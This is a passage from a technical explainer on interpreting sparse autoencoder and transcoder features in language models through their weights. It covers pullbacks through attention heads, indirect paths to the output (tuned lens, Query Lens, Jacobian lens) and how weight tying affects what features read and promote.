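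In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two was 0.85 for countries and capitals, both when the head could attend only to the country and when it attended normally. For words and their last letters, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 with normal attention. With context, the weights therefore predict some operations well and others poorly. These correlations were measured on relations chosen in advance, such as capitals or synonyms, so they support using the weights to test a specific hypothesis about a head more than they support trusting the top entries of a pulled-back list.

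Elhelo and Geva also warn that tokens with long embeddings can dominate the highest scores. Their alternative is to select the tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthens most relative to their original length, then look at what the head does with those tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the pairs selected this way had almost no overlap with the highest-scoring pairs.

For a head in a later layer, the original embeddings may be a poor guide to what it finds at the other position, just as they are for a feature. They can be replaced with extended embeddings, or the pullback can be combined with inheritance. Dunefsky and colleagues did the latter for the GPT-2 features that help complete a range of years. They pulled each feature back through one head, found the ten first-layer features with the strongest connections to the result, and scored each token by

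$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \left(g_i \cdot W_{OV}^{\top} f\right)\left(f_i \cdot e_t\right),$$

where $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of first-layer feature $i$. The formula is practical but loses the threshold of the first-layer features. If a token has a score of −3 for one of them, that feature is probably silent and contributes nothing, but the formula still multiplies the −3 by the connection weight. Using the first-layer feature's activation on each token instead would fix this with little extra work.

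### What the weights leave open

A pullback assumes that the head attends to the right position. In the example with "Piotr", the feature fires on "Smith" only if the head gives "Piotr" more than a quarter of its attention. That share depends on what both positions contain and on every other position competing for attention, and the OV matrix doesn't encode any of this. A token could top a pulled-back list even if the head never attends to it.

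Circuit Tracer treats the prompt's attention patterns as fixed, so its graphs don't explain why a head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of feature interactions and adds this information to the circuit diagrams. Neuronpedia now also has a tool that includes attention in its graphs. Both help explain a feature's behaviour on a particular prompt, but neither turns a pullback into a list that holds for every text.

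Normalization also varies with the text, and each step along a path can add another divisor. If the divisor before the toy head were 2, "Piotr" would contribute 0.5 instead of 1, and the pre-activation on "Smith" would be zero, so the feature would not activate. The order within one list usually stays the same, but comparing a direct score with a score through a head is less reliable because their divisors differ. Gemma-2 also normalizes each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a pullback has to include that normalization's gains too.

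Whether an inherited token activates a feature depends on whether the earlier feature fires and contributes enough. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give the example of L3F9607, a Gemma-2-2B feature that fires on Python code using the plotting library matplotlib. An earlier feature that fires on "plots" and "plotted" has a strong, plausible connection to it. Neither token activates L3F9607 by itself, but "receptor" does, through its embedding, and it appears often in the feature's top passages. We can't tell from the weights whether the connection to the plotting feature matters inside matplotlib code, where other contributions help the pre-activation over the threshold, or is noise.

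### Counting the paths

The lists so far follow one route at a time, but input reaches a deep feature through many. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, point out that inserting SAEs and transcoders makes a model's computation through OV matrices and MLPs strictly linear. A researcher can then write a feature's pre-activation as a sum of contributions from separate paths.

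GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, as *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) sets out. Consider a feature in the transcoder of layer 8, counting from zero. The attention layer of layer 8 runs before its MLP, so nine attention layers can contribute to the feature. If paths through MLPs are left aside, the numbers are:

| Heads on the path | Calculation | Paths |
|---|---|---|
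| 0 | Direct path | 1 |
| 1 | 9 × 12 | 108 |
| 2 | 36 × 12 × 12 | 5,184 |
| 3 | 84 × 12 × 12 × 12 | 145,152 |

The 36 is the number of ways to choose two different layers out of nine, and the 84 is the number of ways to choose three. Heads in the same layer can't feed each other, because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it. For a path with two heads, the encoder vector goes back through the later head first, then the earlier one.

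Transcoder features add far more paths. With 24,576 features per layer, 196,608 paths pass through a single earlier feature and no head. About 10.6 million pass through a single earlier feature and then a head that carries its output to another position. Each path has its own score for every token in the vocabulary.

Computing 108 lists for one feature is easy, but chance results make them harder to read. On average, 1.6 tokens per list exceed a z-score of 4 by chance, which amounts to about 170 tokens over all the one-head paths and about 8,300 over the two-head paths. A list found by searching through thousands of paths therefore needs a much stricter test than one computed for a path chosen in advance.

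The random baseline also has to use vectors pulled back through the same head. Each of GPT-2's OV matrices has a rank of at most 64, so every vector pulled back through a given head lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Tokens whose embeddings have large components in that subspace will top the lists of many unrelated features, and the baseline shows which tokens those are.

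The heads with the longest pulled-back vectors can have the largest effect, so it makes sense to start with them. Individual paths through more heads usually matter less, because each head multiplies the contribution by the share of attention it gives a position. For example, two heads that each give a position 30 percent of their attention together multiply it by 0.09. Dunefsky and colleagues found that pullbacks through attention tended to be harder to interpret than connections at the same position.

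### How noise builds up along a chain

Errors also accumulate through inheritance, because a feature passes its tokens on to every later feature with a strong connection to it. If four out of five correct tokens stay correct at each step, and no wrong token becomes correct again by chance, about half of the original tokens are still correct after three steps and about a third after five. One bad list in an early layer can also affect hundreds of later lists.

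Connections in real models are noisy enough for this to matter. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe L21F199, a feature that fires mainly on plant-dwelling insects, especially their larvae. One of the features most strongly connected to it is associated with questions and FAQ pages. Other strongly connected features have lists that mix related and unrelated tokens, so discarding the whole feature would lose the related tokens and keeping it would add the unrelated ones. They found connections in the middle layers particularly noisy, because many features there fire only in specific contexts, and later layers inherit from them.

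This is why their procedure checks candidates at every layer instead of once at the end. If an unrelated token fails to activate a feature, later features don't inherit it through that feature. But the check can also carry its own mistakes forward. If "plots" helps L3F9607 fire inside matplotlib code but fails to activate it in isolation, the check removes "plots" both from L3F9607 and from what every later feature inherits through it.

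## Effects that reach the output through later layers and attention

Logit weights, like de-embedding scores, cover only the direct path. Every attention head and MLP after the feature's layer can read what the feature writes to the residual stream and add its own output. These outputs also change the logits, sometimes by more than the feature's direct effect.

In the toy model, the feature fires at 1.5 on "kowski" and writes $(0, 1.5, 3)$, which directly adds 4.5 to the logit for "said". Now add a feature in a later layer, with encoder vector $(0, 0, 1)$, decoder vector $(0, -1, -1)$ and no bias. It reads the write at a strength of 3 and adds $(0, -3, -3)$ to the stream:

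| Route | Change in the logit for "said" |
|---|---|
| Direct path | +4.5 |
| Through the later feature | −6 |
| Total | −1.5 |

"Said" is still at the top of the first feature's list, although the feature now makes "said" less likely.

A researcher can look for such cases in the weights. The first feature's decoder vector has a dot product of 2 with the later feature's encoder vector, and the later feature's logit weight for "said" is −2. The path through the later feature therefore contributes −4 to the logit per unit of the first feature's activation, compared with +3 from the direct path. As on the input side, the calculation holds only if the later feature fires.

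### Cancelled, transformed and carried elsewhere

McDougall and colleagues studied an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that cancels writes in a similar way. If earlier layers promote a token that already appears in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. A feature's top tokens may therefore get a smaller boost in texts that already contain them.

Later MLPs can also transform what a feature writes. An early feature that marks Polish surnames might have no recognizable tokens in its own logit list, while a later MLP responds to its output by promoting "Warsaw".

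Logit weights describe only a feature's effect on the prediction at the position where it fires, but attention heads can carry what the feature writes to other positions. Multiplying the decoder vector by a head's OV matrix, and the result by the unembedding matrix, gives the tokens that the feature promotes at those positions through that head. Suppose a later head in the toy model has the same OV matrix as the one that read "Piotr". It turns the decoder vector $(0, 1, 2)$ into $(0.5, 0, 0)$, which gives "the" a weight of 0.5 and "said" a weight of 0. If the feature fires at 1.5 and the head at a later position puts 40 percent of its attention on the feature's position, the logit for "the" rises by 0.3 there, even though the feature's direct logit weight for "the" is zero.

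The final normalization also changes the result, as it did for "the" in the earlier toy calculation. Each later layer also normalizes the residual stream before reading it, so a large write can weaken that layer's response to everything else at the same position.

### Writes that steer attention

Some features write vectors that mainly affect where heads attend. A head multiplies the stream at the current position by a query matrix, and the stream at each position it could attend to by a key matrix. It takes the dot product of the query vector with each key vector, and a softmax converts the results into the amount of attention each position gets. A toy feature that wrote $(0, 1, -1)$ would have a logit weight of zero for both "said" and "the", but that vector could still affect which position a head attends to.

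Liu and Deng looked for such features by multiplying decoder vectors by the query and key matrices of the next layer. For features $i$ and $j$ and one head, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q\,\hat{g}_i)\cdot(W_K\,\hat{g}_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $\hat{g}_i$ is a decoder vector after normalization and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in a query vector. They then applied a softmax over all features $j$, as if every feature in the dictionary were a position competing for attention. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95 percent of its attention to ten other features or fewer. It is a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25 percent of their attention on average.

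| Model | Query specialists | With a cut-off of 50% | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 59.3% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 72.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 21.1% | 0.9% |

Most features that qualify do so in only a few heads. In the Gemma-2 models, the shares rise and fall every two layers, matching how the models alternate between attention to nearby text and to the full text.

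To test the specialists on real text, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the head's attention by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The median was between 0.010 and 0.246, depending on the layer. If a head divides its attention equally between two positions, a divergence of 0.010 corresponds to a shift to 43 and 57 percent, and 0.246 to a shift to 19 and 81 percent. Ablating non-specialists that had a similar decoder length and fired at the same position gave a median of at most 0.0017. The specialist had the larger effect in 93 to 100 percent of pairs.

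Ablating a key hub changed the attention it received from later positions by a median of 0.0001 to 0.003. The change is small partly because it is averaged over dozens of positions, but it was still typically 9 to 37 times the effect of ablating the matched feature.

This is good evidence that the weights identify features that influence attention, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and Deng tested each specialist where it fired most strongly, while the matched feature only had to be active there, so the matched feature's contribution may have been much smaller.

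The shares of specialists are less reliable than the ablation results. The calculation covers only the next layer, so it misses features that later heads use. It also makes each feature compete with 16,383 or 32,767 others, although Liu and Deng note that perhaps only a few hundred are active on a real input. A feature that others outscore in this calculation could still receive most of a head's attention in an actual text. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's larger dictionary may partly explain its low share, because each feature has more competitors and because a larger SAE may split one function between several features with weaker scores.

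Normalizing each decoder vector alone probably has the opposite effect, because it gives the vector the full length of a normalized stream, while a feature usually supplies only part of that length. If two features each supplied a fifth of the length at their positions, their real contribution to the attention score would be a twenty-fifth of the calculated one. The softmax would then spread attention much more evenly, and fewer features would qualify. The formula also omits the distance between positions, which Gemma and Llama models encode inside attention. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams*, a post that links features through each head's query, key and OV matrices, explicitly makes the same simplification.

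In most layers of the Gemma-2 models, features that fail the token-list tests have higher attention scores on average than features that pass. Some lists may therefore look meaningless because the feature acts through attention. But the two groups' scores overlap heavily, and in Llama's early layers, features with coherent de-embedding lists can have the higher scores. A meaningless list is a good reason to compute a feature's query and key scores, but it doesn't predict what an individual feature's scores will be.

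### Coordinates that drift between layers

Reading a feature from its logit weights also assumes that a direction means the same thing at the feature's layer as at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding matrix. Earlier layers can store a concept along any direction that suits the computation that follows.

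Layers change the stream only by adding to it, so a concept can move only if a later layer reads it along one direction and writes it along another. If the later toy feature had the decoder vector $(1, 0, -1)$ instead, it would move the 3 in the third entry to the first, turning the write $(0, 1.5, 3)$ into $(3, 1.5, 0)$. The total effect would be 3 for "the" and 1.5 for "said", but the logit weights show an effect only on "said". If a layer's concepts all move in much the same way, a single matrix could correct the lists for all of its features.

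The tuned lens was an early attempt at such a correction, in 2023. For each layer, it learns a matrix and a constant vector that transform the stream so that the unembedding gives something close to the model's final prediction. A later objection, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also reports, is that this training rewards correlation instead of causal influence. The lens can learn that a certain state usually precedes an answer even if changing that state would leave the answer unchanged. When a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step.

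It is also unclear how much of the difference between layers the tuned lens removes. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers. They expected a feature that fired at one layer to stay active in later ones, since the stream carries information forward. But on a given token, features were often active at only one layer. Applying a tuned lens to the streams first didn't clearly make features active at more layers. Either drift between layers isn't the main reason features are confined to one layer, or the tuned lens doesn't correct it well enough.

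### Query Lens

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add the later layers' responses to the logit weights directly. Their method uses Jacobians, matrices that describe how each entry of a component's output changes when each entry of its input changes slightly. With $J_k$ for the Jacobian of the $k$-th attention layer or MLP after the feature, and $n$ such components, the new scores are

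$$W_U\,(I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,g.$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the write on unchanged, and $J_k$ adds the component's response. Keeping only the identity matrices gives the ordinary logit weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives $2^n$ terms, one for each path through the later components, but nobody has to compute them separately:

```text
u = g
for each later attention layer and MLP, in order:
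    u = u + J @ u       # J: the component's Jacobian
score = U @ u
```

In the toy model, the later feature's response to $(0, 1, 2)$ is $(0, -2, -2)$, so `u` becomes $(0, -1, 0)$ and "said" scores −1. Multiplying this score by an activation of 1.5 gives the −1.5 in the first table. Automatic differentiation can compute each product `J @ u` without building the full matrix, so a score takes about as much computation as one pass through the later layers.

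The method depends on input text as well as the weights, because a Jacobian varies with what the model is processing. Lee and colleagues took the model's internal states from 32,768 tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. When they repeated this with three different samples on GPT-2 small, 89 percent of the tokens that appeared in any of the three output lists appeared in all of them. But all three samples came from the Pile, so this doesn't establish that the lists would be the same for code or another language.

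An input-side version works backwards from the encoder vector to the embeddings. It ranks tokens by how much replacing the current token with each one would raise the pre-activation.

In the output test, the team set each feature's activation to a fixed value on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking of next tokens. The output score is the share of these tokens that also appear in the method's top 25. For the input score, the team collected at least 20 passages in which the feature fires and took the most strongly activating token from each. The score is the share of these tokens that appear in the input-side top 25.

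| Model | Output: logit weights | Output: tuned lens | Output: Query Lens | Input: de-embeddings | Input: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 21.7% |

The gains on the output side are small. In GPT-2 small, the average list has about four of the 25 tokens right instead of three, and in the two largest models the confidence intervals overlap. Some of the low scores may be due to the test. A token already near the top of the ranking can't rise much, so the test can miss a feature that makes a likely token nearly certain.

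The input-side gains are much larger, but they don't all come from adding indirect paths. Query Lens also subtracts the current token's embedding from every other embedding and scales the results to equal length, while the de-embedding baseline uses the embeddings unchanged. Running the baseline with the same adjustments would show how much the indirect paths contribute.

The tuned lens did not improve output scores, although it brought predictions from whole residual streams much closer to the model's final output. Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the lens being trained on full streams, which combine many active features, whereas a single decoder vector has a different length and structure. The lens's constant vector is probably another problem, because it adds the same token scores to every feature in a layer.

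Query Lens lists are also more coherent. When a language model rated the output lists from 0 to 10, those from Query Lens averaged 5.3 to 7.0, depending on the model, compared with 4.1 to 5.1 for ordinary logit weights. For one feature at the start of GPT-2 small, the logit weights favour "resil", "soDeliveryDate" and "Haram", while Query Lens finds "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". This example shows what indirect paths can reveal, but Lee and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it shouldn't be taken as typical.

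The method also works for transcoders, where the product starts after the feature's own MLP. On Qwen-3-4B, the output score rose from 1.3 to 6.9 percent.

### When indirect paths make the list worse

Including more paths doesn't always help. In a separate test on Gemma-3-1B, Lee and colleagues compared the direct path, a version that adds each component's response to the original write, and the full product, which also includes responses to other responses. Relative variance measures how much the full result changes with the context, from 0 for no change to 1 for very large changes:

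| Layer | Direct path | With single responses | All paths | Relative variance, all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

Ordinary logit weights work best for features in layers close to the output. Few later layers remain to change what the feature writes, and according to Lee and colleagues, including those layers' responses adds more noise than useful information. For features in earlier layers, the indirect paths matter more, but they also vary more from text to text. Even the best list at layer 7 contains only about one of the 25 tokens that rise most, so early-layer lists need caution whichever method produced them.

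The single-response version is a sensible default because it matches or beats the full product at all four layers and varies much less between contexts. For features in the last few layers, the ordinary logit weights are simpler and probably better.

Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small set of directions. If so, a write could strongly affect one layer and barely affect another. They fitted a map from decoder vectors to the responses of each later layer in GPT-2 small, restricting every map to 64 dimensions. Maps into the same layer had an average overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.15 for maps into different layers and about 0.08 expected by chance.

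However, they measured the overlap between the maps' column spaces, which contain the layer's responses. The result therefore supports the claim that each layer writes its responses along characteristic directions. To test what a layer reads, they would need to compare the row spaces, which determine the part of the decoder vector that the map uses.

### Jacobians for one input and for many

A feature's logit weights and its query and key scores are the same for every text, but they leave out most indirect paths to the output. A Jacobian computed through all the later layers includes those paths, and it has to be computed separately for each input.

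In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) computes a "detached" Jacobian by holding attention patterns, normalization divisors and the nonlinear parts of the MLPs at their values for one text. The resulting matrices, one per input token, reproduce the model's final output vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. They are inaccurate even for slightly different inputs, so each new text needs its own set. Computing them for an eight-token text takes about ten seconds on Llama 3.2 3B.

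An ordinary Jacobian, like those in Query Lens, describes the effect of a small change in a feature's activation, which can differ even in sign from the feature's total effect. Suppose the later toy feature, with decoder vector $(0, -1, -1)$, has a bias of −2. On "kowski", it is inactive until the first feature's activation exceeds 1. When the first feature's activation is 1.5, the later feature's activation is 1, which lowers the "said" logit by 2. The first feature's total effect on that logit is therefore $4.5 - 2 = +2.5$. The Jacobian is still −1, because each further unit of the first feature's activation would raise the logit by 3 directly and lower it by 4 through the later feature.

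Averaging Jacobians over many texts again gives a fixed reading, one that is the same for every input. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they compute the Jacobian from that layer's residual stream to the final one and average it over 1,000 prompts. The average includes effects on the same position and all later ones, so the lens also picks up words the model may produce later in the text.

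They use the resulting matrix to interpret whole residual streams, but it can also be applied to a decoder vector $g$. The token scores are then $W_U\,\bar{J}_\ell\,g$, where $\bar{J}_\ell$ is the average at layer $\ell$. Once someone has computed the matrix, these scores take only one more matrix multiplication than logit weights. The scores also depend on the texts used for the average, a problem that He and colleagues call corpus conditionality.

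Averaging can also produce a result that holds for no text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. In the toy model with the bias of −2, the score for "said" is −1 when the later feature fires and +3 when it does not. If the two cases are equally common, the average is +1, which is wrong in both. Printing the spread of the scores across texts alongside their average would reveal this.

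The J-lens is also least useful in early layers, where ordinary logit weights most need correcting. Gurnee and colleagues describe its output in roughly the first third of the model as noisy and largely uninterpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it is most informative in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. These findings concern whole residual streams, so single decoder vectors may behave differently. If the direct and averaged scores for an important token have opposite signs, ablating the feature on a few texts is a better way to check whether it raises or lowers the token's logit than computing a third list.

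## Comparing what a feature reads with what it promotes

If a feature's encoder and decoder vectors point the same way and the model has tied embeddings, the feature's two lists rank the tokens almost identically, with differences only from normalization. If either condition fails, the lists can differ, and the difference may reflect what the feature computes.

### Why an SAE's two vectors are similar

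A residual-stream SAE feature has to detect a direction and then put it back. Using one vector for both would be simplest if features didn't overlap. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that decoder vectors represent what a feature contributes to the reconstruction, while encoder vectors also have to limit interference from other features that point in similar directions.

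Suppose two features have decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the first feature also used $(1, 0)$ as its encoder vector, it would receive an input of 0.6 whenever the second feature's direction was present at strength 1. The encoder vector $(1, -0.75)$ prevents this because its dot product is 1 with the first decoder vector and 0 with the second. Its cosine with the first decoder vector is 0.8.

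This can make the two token lists differ. With tied embeddings, a token whose embedding is $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a logit weight of 0.6 for the first feature but a de-embedding score of 0. A feature for cold might therefore promote "ice" without firing on it, because a neighbouring feature already covers ice. Some mismatch is normal in an SAE, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also attributes it to the different roles of the encoder and decoder vectors.

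Liu and Deng measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine averaged about 0.8 but dipped to about 0.55 in the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine was well below Gemma's at every depth.

If token vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between the two profiles in a tied model would equal this cosine. At a cosine of 0.8, a token with a z-score of 5 on the promoted side would average 4 on the reading side, which would still put it roughly in the top ten of Gemma's 256,000 tokens. At 0.55, it would average 2.75, a score that about 760 tokens would exceed by chance. So the two lists of top tokens are nearly the same in most of Gemma-2-9B's layers, but can be quite different in its early layers.

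Liu and Deng cite the cosines as a reason to compute both lists. That is convincing for Llama, but the second list adds little in most of Gemma-2-9B.

The second list can still help catch mistakes in the code. In a tied model, the correlation between the two profiles should be close to the cosine between the two vectors that multiply the token matrix, after any normalization gains are applied. If the cosine is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.1, the likely cause is a programming error, such as pairing the encoder vector of one feature with the decoder vector of another.

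### Pass rates by depth

Liu and Deng applied their classifier for coherent lists to both sides of every feature. These are the average pass rates over all layers:

| Model | Embeddings | Read list passes | Promoted list passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Tied | 24.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Tied | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate | 8.9% | 20.8% |

In both Gemma models, the rates on both sides are high in the first layers, fall towards the middle and rise again near the output. The high cosines make a large overlap likely between the features that pass on each side, but the nearly equal averages don't establish it.

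In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent read lists are common in the first layers, but their share falls quickly and is negligible after the first third of the model. The share of promoted lists that are coherent starts near zero and climbs to over 50 percent at the last layer. The two shares cross at layer 11, where fewer than 1 percent of features have a coherent list of either kind.

The low average for Llama's read lists is therefore misleading. If nearly all the passing features are in the first 11 of its 32 layers, the average there is about 26 percent, similar to Gemma's overall rate. In Llama, read lists are worth computing in the early layers and promoted lists in the later ones. Around layer 11, neither list is likely to give a usable label.

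### How much weight tying explains

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to weight tying. In their account, separate input and output embeddings lead the SAE to learn early features that recognize input tokens and late features that predict output tokens.

A simpler version of this explanation doesn't require any change in what the SAE learns. Early in any model, the residual stream still contains much of the input embedding, and by the end it has to line up with the unembedding. In a tied model, we can use the same matrix to read features at both ends, which gives a U-shaped curve. With separate matrices, the embedding works only for the early layers and the unembedding only for the late ones, so Llama's two curves would also form a U if combined.

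In a tied model, an early feature that recognizes "cat" and writes a vector similar to the embedding of "cat" will have "cat" at the top of its promoted list, even if the model never uses the feature to predict that word. The high pass rate of promoted lists in Gemma's early layers is therefore weak evidence that the features there make predictions.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of tying, because Llama and Gemma also differ in their training data, vocabularies and SAEs. The Llama SAEs have twice as many features per layer as those for Gemma-2-9B. A larger dictionary could change how many features pass, but it is hard to see why it would make read lists coherent in early layers and promoted lists coherent in late ones. The cut-offs are also an unlikely cause of this pattern. Liu and Deng took the read-list cut-offs from an early layer and the promoted-list cut-offs from a later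 one, but they did the same for Gemma, where both curves are U-shaped.

The encoder-decoder cosine is a more serious alternative. Llama's lists could differ because its SAE vectors differ, its embedding matrices differ, or both. Computing the two missing combinations, decoder vectors with the embedding matrix and encoder vectors with the unembedding matrix, would help separate these causes. If both vectors give coherent lists with the embedding matrix in early layers and with the unembedding matrix in late ones, the matrices explain the pattern. If the pattern follows the vectors instead, the SAE is the more likely cause. This test takes only two more matrix multiplications per layer.

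*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) provides controlled evidence that tying changes the matrix itself. It compares two training runs of OLMo-1B, one with tied embeddings and one without. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied run's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. The paper attributes this to the output layer's stronger influence on the shared matrix early in training. So a de-embedding in a tied model uses a matrix that training shaped mainly for prediction. The experiment didn't involve sparse features, but training SAEs in the same way on both runs would isolate the effect of tying much better than comparing Llama with Gemma.

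Results from a second Llama model give some support to the tying explanation. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), the Llama-3.2 models have tied embeddings. In transcoders for the 1-billion-parameter version, Golimblevskaia and colleagues counted the features that at least one token activates in isolation. The share of such features fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in later layers, whereas the read lists of Llama-3.1-8B never recovered. But this count includes tokens that features inherit from earlier layers, so the recovery may not come from the direct lists.

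The same study shows that tying isn't enough to produce a U-shape. GPT-2 has tied embeddings too, but its share of token-based features didn't drop in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the drop in Llama and Gemma comes from rotary position embedding, which encodes position inside attention. This is a guess, because the study compares only three models and they differ in many other ways. Tying probably explains why Llama-3.1-8B's two curves separate, but not why token lists become less useful in the middle layers of some models.

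Large models are more likely to have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, as Llama-3.1-8B does. *Kronecker Embeddings* notes that tying the two remains common in small and medium models, while DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B keep them separate.

### Rules from one token to another

A transcoder learns to turn an MLP's input into its output, so a transcoder feature need not write back what it reads. The toy feature from the earlier sections has the encoder vector $(2, 1, 0)$ and the decoder vector $(0, 1, 2)$, and the cosine between them is only 0.2. It reads "kowski" and promotes "said", so its lists together form a simple rule that predicts a verb of speech after a surname.

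Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that many token-based features in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, five layers from the output, link a word to one that commonly follows it, such as "apologize" to "for" or "will" to "be". Either list alone would give a poor label. In the "apologize" example, the read list suggests a feature about apologies, while the promoted list suggests one for a common preposition. Paired lists work well for these collocation features because the input is a specific token and few layers remain to change the output.

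Features that promote longer phrases are harder to identify this way. Another feature in the same layer, L21F91, fires on "on" and on certain verbs, but it mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Golimblevskaia and colleagues found this by letting the model continue each passage for 15 tokens and calculating the feature's contribution to each one. After "conducted on", the next token is "the", followed by "basis". Logit weights describe only the next token, so someone comparing the two lists could take L21F91 for an "on the" feature and miss the longer phrase.

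### Reading one year and promoting later ones

The most detailed comparison of what features read with what they promote is a case study in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to add two digits that make the second year later than the first. Earlier work had traced much of this ability to neurons in the layer 10 MLP. In the case study, Dunefsky and colleagues examined the same MLP using its transcoder.

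They first traced which features mattered most on one prompt. This led to transcoder features in layer 10, which received their input from earlier features through head 1 of layer 9. They then made 100 prompts, one for each starting year from 1700 to 1799, and ranked the layer-10 features by how much their activations varied. The prompts differ only in the starting year, so a feature with the same activation on all of them can't carry information about that year.

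The features act at the final "17", which is the same token in every prompt, and the starting year is several positions earlier, so an ordinary de-embedding would help little. The team instead scored the two-digit tokens by tracing each layer-10 feature back through the head to the ten first-layer features most strongly connected to it.

Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens of the connected first-layer features. This is fairly strong evidence that the weights carry the relevant information, because only 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are two-digit numbers. However, the team had used the prompts to choose the head and the layer-10 features. The result therefore supports this account of how the features handle years, but doesn't rule out other uses for them.

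For the output side, they calculated each feature's direct logit attribution to every possible ending year, then plotted both sets of scores against the years in numerical order. In the three features whose activations varied most, the reading scores were highest for a range of years. Each of these features raised the logits of years after its range and lowered those of years before it.

This rule is visible only when the tokens are in numerical order. Two top-ten lists would both contain two-digit numbers, and the obvious label would be "years". It therefore helps to plot both profiles over any set of tokens with a natural order, such as months or ages. Only the shapes of the reading curves are meaningful here, because the team rescaled and shifted them to fit the plots.

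### The feature with a flat profile

To test how many features the task needs, Dunefsky and colleagues took the 100 layer-10 features with the most variable activations, set all but the top $k$ to zero and repeated this for different values of $k$. They did the same with neurons. The measure of success was the probability of a correct ending year minus the probability of an incorrect one,

$$\sum_{y' > y} p_{y'} - \sum_{y' \le y} p_{y'},$$

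averaged over the 100 starting years $y$. The probabilities come from a softmax over the two-digit tokens alone. A model that gave every ending year the same probability would score −0.01.

With fewer than 24 components, the transcoder features did better than the neurons, and a handful recovered most of the original model's performance. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, made the score drop sharply, and Dunefsky and colleagues also plotted the results without it. This feature raised the logits for all the ending years by about the same amount, a much flatter profile than those of the top three features. They suggest that this might explain the poor performance.

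A flat profile can't be the whole explanation, because a perfectly flat direct effect wouldn't change the softmax or the score. Either small departures from flatness matter, or the feature worsens the score indirectly.

Feature 5315 may affect the score through the final normalization. A large write can increase the divisor, which shrinks the differences that other features have created between the years' logits. Suppose there are equally many correct and incorrect years, and the logits of the correct ones are all 3 higher. The score is then about 0.91. If feature 5315 increased the divisor by 50%, the gap would shrink to 2 and the score to 0.76, even though the feature favours no year over another. The write could also affect the score by changing layer 11's output. Removing the feature while holding the final divisor fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

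The feature's activation varies with the starting year, so the feature receives information about that year, but its direct output barely distinguishes between ending years. A researcher who looked only at its input would probably have included it in the mechanism for choosing a later year.

### When a mismatch is informative

A mismatch between the tokens a feature reads and those it promotes is most informative when both lists are coherent and the feature comes from a transcoder. In that case, a feature that reads "apologize" and promotes "for" suggests a rule that a researcher can test. If one list is noise, there is no rule to infer. For example, the read tokens of L20F8684, "Penh" and "Gaulle", are misleading, so pairing them with the feature's promoted tokens would produce a rule that the model doesn't follow.

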